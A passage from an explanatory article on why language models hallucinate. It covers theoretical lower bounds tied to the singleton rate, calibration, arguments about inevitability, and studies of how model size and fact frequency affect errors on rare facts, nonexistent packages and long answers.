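The main reply to premise 4 is that a model may recognise that a pattern does not apply, or that it does not know the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on the large majority of altered riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues had not used extended reasoning with any of the nine models. For arbitrary facts, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience, which means it gave false answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right. Missing knowledge therefore often leads to a fluent wrong answer, but it does not have to. How reliably models can detect that they lack knowledge, and whether they will then act on it, are again empirical questions.

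Longer reasoning does not guarantee that a model will detect an exception. *TuringSpace* (2026) covers models with public parameters that reason at length about interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. In 36 attempts, a model worked out the correct solution and then rejected it. In 89% of these, it relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. Such assumptions appeared in 41% of the attempts in the shortest quarter by reasoning length and 85% of those in the longest. Harder puzzles may have led to both the longer reasoning and the bad assumptions, so the figures do not show that extra thinking caused the failures.

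### Outliers and the case for general repairs

Outliers and exceptions call for opposite changes in a model. Marcus recalls an invented verb from his work with Pinker: "In grim notoriety, Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". The verb sounds unfamiliar, but it follows the ordinary "-ed" rule. "Went" is a familiar word that breaks the rule, which would produce "goed". A learner that applied its rules more widely would do better on strange regular verbs but worse on irregular ones it had not stored. Pinker and Prince's proposal avoids this by letting a remembered form block the rule.

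Marcus argues that neural networks generalise by similarity to their training examples, and so fail on cases very different from all of them. A driverless car needs an abstract rule against running into big things, which would cover most obstacles, including a trailer lying in a position the car has never seen. Marcus doubts that current networks can learn such rules well, and favours hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbols. If he is right, a general repair would work for outliers, and premise 5 is false for them even though current models handle them badly.

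Supporters of the main reply to premise 5 agree with Marcus that one new ability can repair many cases, but disagree with him about where it will come from. In a dispute with Marcus, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that larger networks might develop it through ordinary training. He pointed out that most of the failures Marcus had listed were quickly fixed in later versions of OpenAI's GPT models. His theory is that pattern-matching can become deep enough to approximate logical reasoning, as he thinks it does in people, though he was only about 50% confident in it. Marcus accepted that each version was more likely to get any given example right, but offered to bet that he would still find many failures in GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected Marcus to find them.

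They therefore agreed about both the repaired examples and the new failures, but disagreed about whether the remaining failures come from a lasting defect. A few repaired examples can't settle this. Davis and Marcus (2022) report in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that their original 157 tests of GPT-3 produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses, and that Alexander had taken up six of their prompts. Marcus argues in a later essay, *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, that models would still have trouble with hallucinations and outliers even with more data.

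Scores on a fixed set of varied questions are better evidence than either man's examples. On SimpleBench, a test of trick questions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%, compared with 83.7% for a sample of nine people. Developers are unlikely to have achieved this by correcting one question at a time, although the scores alone are not enough to tell which change was responsible.

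Better reasoning can help a model solve altered riddles, because the answer is in the question, but it can't produce a stranger's birthday. Stored facts may still be useful beyond the questions they directly answer. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may be able to combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases, but the model would still need an outside source for a birthday it has never seen.

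Premise 5 also conflates two meanings of "repair", supplying the right answer and preventing the false one. Supplying the right answer about an arbitrary fact does require that particular fact, whether the model stores it or looks it up. But a single habit of abstaining could prevent false answers about millions of birthdays at once. A question about the king of France in 1900 needs only this second kind of repair, because France had no king then. So premise 5 does not follow from the first four, even if they are all true. Whether developers can train such a habit without making models refuse questions they could have answered is an empirical question.

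## A proof that models err on facts seen only once

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a pretrained model hallucinates about arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. The bound is roughly the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. The proof is in the paper with the PGGB question, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 after a preprint in September 2025. The theorem extends one that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for models that receive no questions and never abstain. Both results hold even if the training text contains no errors.

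### Judging statements and producing them

The proof uses the fact that any language model can also be used to classify texts as valid or erroneous. A model that classifies them badly must also generate errors.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. For one person's birthday, V contains the statement with the true date, and also "I don't know", while E contains the statements with the other 364 dates. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the texts come from the same source as the training data, and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model accepts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Its misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. Theorem 1 states:

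error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that those texts make up.

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the classifier accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Every accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

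Now suppose the valid texts that the model rejects make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, texts that the model rejects must also make up 20% of its output. Hardly any of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 20% is therefore errors, which is again twice the 10% that the rejected valid texts add to the misclassification rate.

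The bound can be close to the actual error rate. Suppose the birthdays of 100 people are absent from the training data, and a model spreads its probability evenly over all 36,500 combinations of person and date. Every combination falls just below the threshold, so the model labels them all as errors. Only the true dates are mislabeled, which gives a misclassification rate of 50% because true dates and errors carry equal weight in the test. Since no combination is accepted, δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 100/36,400, or 99.73%, and the actual error rate, 364/365, is the same to two decimal places.

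### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Theorem 1 requires only a weak form of calibration, namely a small δ, which pretraining tends to produce.

Suppose the texts that a model accepts make up 80% of real text but only 70% of its output, so δ is 0.1. Raising the probabilities of all these texts by the same small factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the average penalty that pretraining aims to minimise. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the initial rate of this reduction. Whenever δ is above zero, a simple adjustment of this kind can lower the penalty, so a model flexible enough to make it should end up with a small δ.

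Calibration does not require knowledge. A model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero, just as a forecaster can be calibrated by announcing the average chance of rain every day. OpenAI's preprint reproduces charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The charts cover only the choice between the letters A to D, so they are indirect evidence about whole texts.

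The theorem is consistent with the existence of models that never make errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" has a δ close to 1, unless the training text consists mostly of such answers. A model that only repeats texts from its training data has a δ equal to the share of real text missing from that data. It also gives every new true statement zero probability, which incurs an infinite penalty. A perfect copy of the real distribution would be both calibrated and free of errors, but OpenAI notes that learning it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

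### Estimating what the training data missed

To apply Theorem 1 to birthdays, Kalai and colleagues need to know how much the training data missed. They use an estimate devised by Alan Turing, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 50/1,000, or 5%. This is because, if any one butterfly is removed from the catch, its species is missing from the other 999 exactly when it is one of the 50.

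In the same way, the singleton rate estimates the chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone absent from the training data. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers, and that each training example gives either that answer or "I don't know".

The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues treats a birthday missing from the training data as if it were drawn at random after training, which is valid because that birthday had no influence on the model. If the model accepts only one of the 365 dates, it almost always rejects the true one but rarely accepts a random wrong one. If it accepts all of them, it never rejects the true one but always accepts a wrong one. However many dates it accepts, the two kinds of mistake average out to a misclassification rate of one half. Theorem 1 doubles this rate,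 so the whole share of missing birthdays counts toward the model's error rate.

The result is Theorem 3, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and N is the number of training examples.

For birthdays, |E_c| is 364. Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and there are a billion training examples. The term 2/364 is about 0.55 percentage points and the term with N is about 0.50, so together they lower the bound by about one point. A well-calibrated pretrained model therefore gives a wrong date at least about 19% of the time, though the bound is slightly lower if δ is not quite zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random otherwise. Its error rate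 in this example would be at most about 20%, so nobody could prove a much higher bound under the same assumptions.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If 100 examples mention ten celebrities eight times each and 20 other people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although two thirds of the people are singletons. The 19% is also a share of all birthday questions, assuming each question comes up as often as it does in the training data. The proof counts errors about people who never appear there, and uses those who appear once only when estimating how many others are missing. A real network may also forget a birthday it has seen once, which would add to its errors.

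The guarantee is much weaker with less data. With a million training examples, the term with N would rise to about 11.8 points, and the bound would fall below 8%. The guarantee also weakens when questions have few possible answers. With ten wrong answers, the term 2/|E_c| is 20 points, enough to cancel the singleton rate in this example.

The bound gives no information about national capitals. Every capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is about zero and the bound is zero or negative. This does not prove that models get capitals right, though Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong.

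Some facts appear only once even in a collection the size of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates, and that many meeting notes and posts contain unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. They add that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once even as the collection grows.

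### When the model is the problem

A model can also err on facts that appear often, because it represents them badly. Kalai and colleagues consider a family of models and the lowest misclassification rate any of them could achieve. By Theorem 1, every model in the family has an error rate of at least twice that lowest rate, minus the same small terms.

Trigram models are a clear case, with a misclassification rate of one half on the pair of sentences ending in "her mind" and "his mind". For questions with C choices, one correct answer and no option to abstain, Theorem 4 gives a bound that does not depend on calibration:

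error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible misclassification rate

With two choices, this is 2 × ½ × ½, or one half. More training text would not help a trigram model.

Letter counting is similar. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one D. If the two models had similar training data, as OpenAI assumes, the difference lies in the model rather than in missing facts.

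Invented references to books and articles probably belong here too. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a title usually appears on personal web pages, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, except for very recent work, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these errors are not statistically necessary, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model's parameters must store much more than titles. They argue that consulting a database could help even if it contained only facts from the training data. Such a database would not help with a birthday that the training data never mentioned.

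### How far the assumptions hold

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text to show that models would err even with clean data. They expect real error rates to be higher.

They expect the same from their assumption that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data, but this is less certain. Unfamiliar kinds of question may well cause more errors, but if people mostly ask about celebrities, birthdays missing from the training data will come up less often than the singleton rate suggests.

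The assumption of one random correct answer suits birthdays well, except that a date can be written in different ways, which Kalai and colleagues say could make errors more frequent. Many other facts are easier to guess. For example, a model that has never read about someone can still make a good guess at their native language from their name and home town. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that if all unseen statements were equally unlikely to be true, as Kalai and Vempala assume, no model could make a discovery. They assume instead that some unseen statements are plausible. If each plausible statement has a 20% chance of being true, a model that proposes them should make about one discovery for every four errors.

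Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose a material's chemical formula from its properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. When this share rose, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b proposed more correct formulas that were not in its training data, and more false ones. This supports the link between singletons and new statements, but it also shows that preventing a model from stating anything absent from its training data would suppress true answers as well as false ones.

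### Tests of the singleton relation

Kalai and colleagues cite one follow-up study, which they say "largely corroborates" the relation. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models that predict each item from the previous one. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

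At the upper end, the theorem would allow a rate as low as 50% only if miscalibration was also around 50 points. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but they used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it.

Miao and Kearns also trained four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer hallucinations. To change the models' calibration while keeping the singleton rate at about 28%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training. The smallest model became less calibrated, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% because its output concentrated on facts it had learned well. But late repetition made the two GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Only early repetition reduced their hallucination rates, by 8–10%. Poor calibration therefore allows a low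 hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one.

These results are good evidence for the direction of the relation but weaker evidence for its exact size in current models, which are far larger and trained on much more varied text. The study is also not fully independent of the theory. It lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai's and Vempala's initials and affiliations.

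### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite its title, the 2023 paper states that its result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's preprint says hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and describes a simple system that would never hallucinate. The system uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

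The bound allows a model to make fewer errors when δ is larger. Suppose the model in the birthday example, with its singleton rate of 20%, learns in post-training to abstain whenever a person is missing from its training data. It now says "I don't know" much more often than the training text does, which makes it a worse predictor of text but a more reliable source of birthdays. The mismatch raises δ to about 20%, and the bound falls to zero.

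Adding more abstentions to the pretraining text would not by itself make a model abstain on the facts it lacks. A calibrated model abstains as often as the people who wrote the text, and the facts they didn't know have little to do with the ones the model hasn't learned. Post-training can teach a model to abstain where its own knowledge has gaps, although the same *Nature* paper argues that common tests reward guessing instead.

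Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is also not enough to prevent errors. In Kalai and Vempala's original setting, which has no abstentions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some to false ones. More data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The proof assumes that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, so it does not apply to arithmetic, where a rule separates them.

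In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a separate argument from the theory of computation. They treat a language model as a program that gives one output for each input, and count any difference from the correct output as a hallucination. They number all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number all possible questions. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

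The proof is valid, but it defines the truth so as to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues apply it to real models because they consider their formal world part of the real one. Yet a truth defined this way need not resemble anything people ask about, such as capitals or birthdays. The 2025 paper *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* repeats the argument and acknowledges that it assumes a truth defined outside the set of models.

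Xu and colleagues state a further limit on their theorem about individual models. It covers models that learn from pairs of questions and answers, but not those that also receive outside knowledge, for instance from a database.

They also list problems that are hard for more ordinary reasons, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, over a million for n = 20, so a model whose computing time grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ must fail once n is large enough, though it could still say that the task is too long.

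Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model may fail on infinitely many inputs, and prove a slightly stronger version of that claim. They reply that infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. A model that failed on every question longer than a million characters would fail on infinitely many questions, but its users might never ask one. They prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be.

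Enough training data could mean a very large amount. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of the truth, so the learner cannot rely on patterns and would probably have to see almost every question that users are likely to ask. For birthdays, the share missing from the training data would have to be close to zero, which is unlikely as long as new obituaries and meeting notes contain facts that appear nowhere else.

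## What larger models fix and what they do not

Most facts people ask about appear many times in the training data, so the singleton bound hardly applies to them. Larger models recall more of these facts, but the gain depends on how often a fact appears, and some errors persist even when the model has stored the fact.

### Frequency and size

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studied models whose training text was public. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it was over four times as accurate as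 a version with 560 million parameters.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for some of the questions. Its accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many documents, so the number of documents accounts for at least some of the difference in accuracy between common and rare facts.

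For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions. That is more than five million times its actual size, and the extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be taken literally.

A newer study puts frequency and size into one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference on whether the work exists, whether its details are right and whether it is relevant. As a stand-in for a topic's frequency in the training data, they used the number of scholarly works about it. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was:

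quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The coefficients imply that a model needs about twice as many parameters to reach the same quality on a topic with a tenth as many works. Raising quality on a single topic from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 30 times as many parameters, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 means multiplying that larger number by about 40.

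The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. It scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, still 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The formula explains only about 60% of the variation in scores, and models of the same size sometimes differed by as much as 0.23, so how developers train a model also matters.

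A model that has stored very little can also repeat the same reference. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recalled less-cited work. The median real reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar relation with questions about people, places and institutions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month as newer models came out. On Li's own questions, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training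 methods have therefore helped small models reason without noticeably increasing the number of rare facts they can recall.

Models can name a famous subject correctly and still get other facts about it wrong. For the most prominent places and organisations in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models seem to need enough mentions of each particular fact to learn it. A text about a famous bridge nearly always names the bridge, but few such texts mention when it opened.

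### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birthday, university, employer and other details at random, so a model could not work them out from a pattern. They then used the model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. One bit can record a choice between two equally likely options.

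Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only about one bit when each appeared 100 times. Li cites a later estimate by other researchers of 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Each date of birth in their data was one of 67,200 possible dates, which takes about 16 bits to store. A model that stored nothing else could hold almost 900 million of them.

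A model with hundreds of billions of parameters therefore probably has enough total capacity to store one stranger's birthday. Too little repetition is a more likely obstacle, because a birthday may appear only once or twice on the web, far fewer than 100 times. The rest of the training text also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the amount of useful knowledge that models stored fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times.

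Some of the loss is avoidable. In the mixture with 100 appearances, adding a marker to the start of all the useful text, much as a web page's text might begin with "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. This one change to the training data helped with every rare fact in the useful text, without anyone having to list the facts. The exact factors may not carry over to real text, which is much less uniform than the artificial biographies used in these experiments.

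### Why each gain costs more than the last

Suppose people ask about a million facts. They ask about the second most popular fact half as often as the most popular, the third a third as often, and so on. A model that has stored the most popular facts, and no others, would do as follows:

| Facts stored | Questions answered correctly | Extra facts stored per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|
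| 1,000 | 52% | |
| 10,000 | 68% | about 560 |
| 100,000 | 84% | about 5,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | about 56,000 |

Every row adds the same 16 points, but each gain takes ten times as many new facts as the one before. If all facts take up the same space, it also takes ten times as many extra parameters. (The match with Li's 16 points is a coincidence, since a longer list of facts would give a smaller gain per row.)

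In practice the cost probably rises faster than this, because facts further down the list appear less often in the training data, and a model stores fewer bits per parameter for facts it has seen less often. A developer can keep reducing errors by building larger models, but the remaining errors will increasingly concern facts that few people ask about, and each of those facts will be expensive to add.

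### Impossible requests and invented packages

Larger models may also get better at recognising that a question has no correct answer. To test this, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests, most of them impossible to fulfil as worded, and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters.

Some requests were theoretically impossible, such as one for a program that counts exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are. Others involved something plausible that does not exist, such as a package of reusable code. Dasu and colleagues asked models to use "express-fastrouter", a name that nobody had published on npm, the main public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages.

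A language model graded the responses, and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample. The hallucination rate in this study is the share of requests for which the model invented something or claimed to do the impossible:

| Model size | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
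| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, but they still invented details about most of the nonexistent packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, did so for all 22 npm and Rust packages. When a user asked for a package called "dotenv-vault-lite", it supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

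The difference fits the distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts. One theorem about memory rules out exact counting in every programming language, however the user words the request. But no theorem or pattern determines whether someone has published a package called "express-fastrouter", and the name looks more credible because it follows the same conventions as real ones. Models accepted only 14% of misspelled names of real packages, compared with 94% of the fictional npm names. A misspelling is close to a name that appears often in the training data, so the model can correct it.

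Newer training methods may account for some of the improvement, since the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026. The fairest comparison is between two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 21 and 117 billion parameters, because they share a training recipe. Both had an overall rate of 46%. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent things (80% against 79%).

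MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better on invented names, with a rate of 31% on plausible but nonexistent things and 50% on npm and Rust packages. DeepSeek-V3.2 is larger and did far worse, so training probably matters more here than size. MiniMax-M3 also reasoned for so long on 28 of 361 prompts that it ran out of its output allowance before answering. With an allowance eight times as large, it finished 23 of the 28.

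In about a fifth of the hallucinations in the study, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Many of these would not count as hallucinations if the definition covered only false statements presented as fact. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that they could have fulfilled, so they were not overcautious in general.

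### Errors on facts the model has stored

A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but not when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

To distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall, the researchers tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either continue the passage or answer a question about the missing detail. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually got at least one of these right. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions, as in the Oasis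 example. They counted the fact as known only if the model usually got all four questions right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them. With reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The gap between popular and rare facts was a few points for storage, but often more than 25 points for recall. Some errors that look like gaps in knowledge are therefore failures to recall stored facts, and better post-training or more reasoning might fix many of them at once.

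This is consistent with Li's finding that models need more parameters to recall more obscure facts. Developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in training data, and much of its content also appears elsewhere. A birthday mentioned in a single obituary is far less likely to be stored in the model. The passage may also help a model narrow down the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that the model could not guess.

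### Probability on the right answer

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for the right answer in the probabilities a model computes just before it answers. They gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests). For every question they listed the accepted forms of the answer, such as "Saint Basil's Cathedral" and "St Basil's Cathedral", and added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin them. They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 20%.

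In one example, the tokens that could begin an accepted name for the cathedral had a combined probability of about 50%, split between "Saint" (24%), "C" (13%) and "St" (12%). The token "Mos", the start of a different answer, had 31%. Because the software picked the single most probable token, it chose "Mos" even though the correct answer had more probability in total.

Commitment failures made up 16% of the errors of the smallest models, which have about a billion parameters. The share rose with size, to 41% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 47% for a Llama model with 70 billion. It rose partly because larger models make fewer errors overall, but also because the number of commitment failures grew. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, commitment failures rose from 401 to 780 of the 3,000 questions, while other errors fell from 2,158 to 879.

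Nearly half of the largest model's errors were commitment failures, but it may not have learned the answer in all of these cases. In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token was acceptable and the answer went wrong later. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that should answer "Adam Smith" but answers "Adam Levine". A high probability on "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had learned the correct answer, since many names begin that way. The evidence is better when even the first token was wrong. Such cases rose from 3.3% of errors in the smallest Llama model to 10.2% in the largest, and from 2.9% to 6.0% for Qwen.

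Post-training apparently makes larger models put more probability on a single answer, which helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. In the stricter cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 33% in the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model to 49% in the largest. In base models of the same sizes, before instruction tuning, it stayed at about 30%, so size alone does not seem to explain the increase.

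### Long answers that get worse

In a long answer, an early mistake can affect everything after it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write long factual answers, split the answers into claims and checked whether outside sources supported each one. Chakrabarti then used a statistical model to estimate how the share of unsupported claims changed over the course of an answer. Chakrabarti treats the share at the start as a sign of missing knowledge, and the increase after that as a sign of failure to use knowledge well.

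The table gives the estimated share of unsupported claims at the start and end for three sizes of Qwen3. The end figures are calculated from the starting share and the relative increase reported in the paper. FActScore tests models on biographies, LongFact++ on long answers about a range of topics, and WildHallucinations on information about things mentioned in real conversations with chatbots.

| Model | FActScore | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
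|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97% → 99% | 63% → 72% | 89% → 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% → 92% | 27% → 49% | 59% → 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% → 45% | 11% → 28% | 45% → 85% |

The largest model started much more truthfully on every test, but its answers then deteriorated more. On LongFact++, its share of unsupported claims rose by about 150%, compared with 14% for the smallest model. However, measuring the relative increase makes the decline look worse for models that start with few unsupported claims. A model that starts with 97% of its claims unsupported can show an increase of at most about 3%, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

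The paper's title goes too far, because Qwen3-32B was still more truthful than Qwen3-0.6B at the end of the answer on all three tests. Across whole answers on LongFact++, 75% of its claims were supported, compared with 37% for the smaller model. But its lead can shrink severely over the course of an answer, as it did on WildHallucinations, from 44 points at the start to about 7 at the end.

One explanation is that each false claim makes the next more likely, because the model continues from text that now contains the error. Qwen3-8B made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one, a risk 1.71 times as high. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 74% and 80%. But writers often begin with the best-known facts about a subject and move on to obscure ones. If models do the same, missing knowledge would explain some of the decline.

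To test the first explanation, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer. The method reduced the spread of the differences between the probabilities the two models assigned to possible next tokens. It held the average difference constant, which was meant to rule out a simple transfer of knowledge. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models. But the method used the stronger model's probabilities to decide which tokens to make less likely, so some of that model's knowledge may still have influenced the answer.

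*PHRBENCH* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether larger models cope better once a falsehood is in the text. It covers science and coding questions that come with either true or false background information. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, lost 4 and 8 points of accuracy respectively when false information replaced true. Each lost about a sixth of its correct answers, so the larger model was proportionally about as vulnerable. But larger models corrected the false information more often.

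### How far the results apply to the strongest models

Researchers can relate errors to size only when developers publish the number of parameters, so studies that compare models by size rely mainly on open models. Most of these are well below the frontier. The largest model in the commitment study has 72 billion parameters, and the largest in the table of long answers has 32 billion. Li uses GPT-5.5's factual recall to estimate that it is equivalent to an open model with about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Even the low end is about 20 times the size of the 72-billion-parameter model.

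Stronger models still make errors of the same general kind. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families. They described a scientist in a way that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which person it was. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the facts they needed.

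Hu and colleagues also wrote everyday questions in which a familiar association suggests the wrong answer. If a car wash is 50 metres away, for example, a person who wants a clean car should drive there, but many models recommend walking because the distance is short. On 500 questions of this kind, Gemini answered 3.6% incorrectly, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. As with the altered riddles, all the information needed was in the question or common knowledge, so storing more facts would not have helped much.

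### Why o3 hallucinated more than o1

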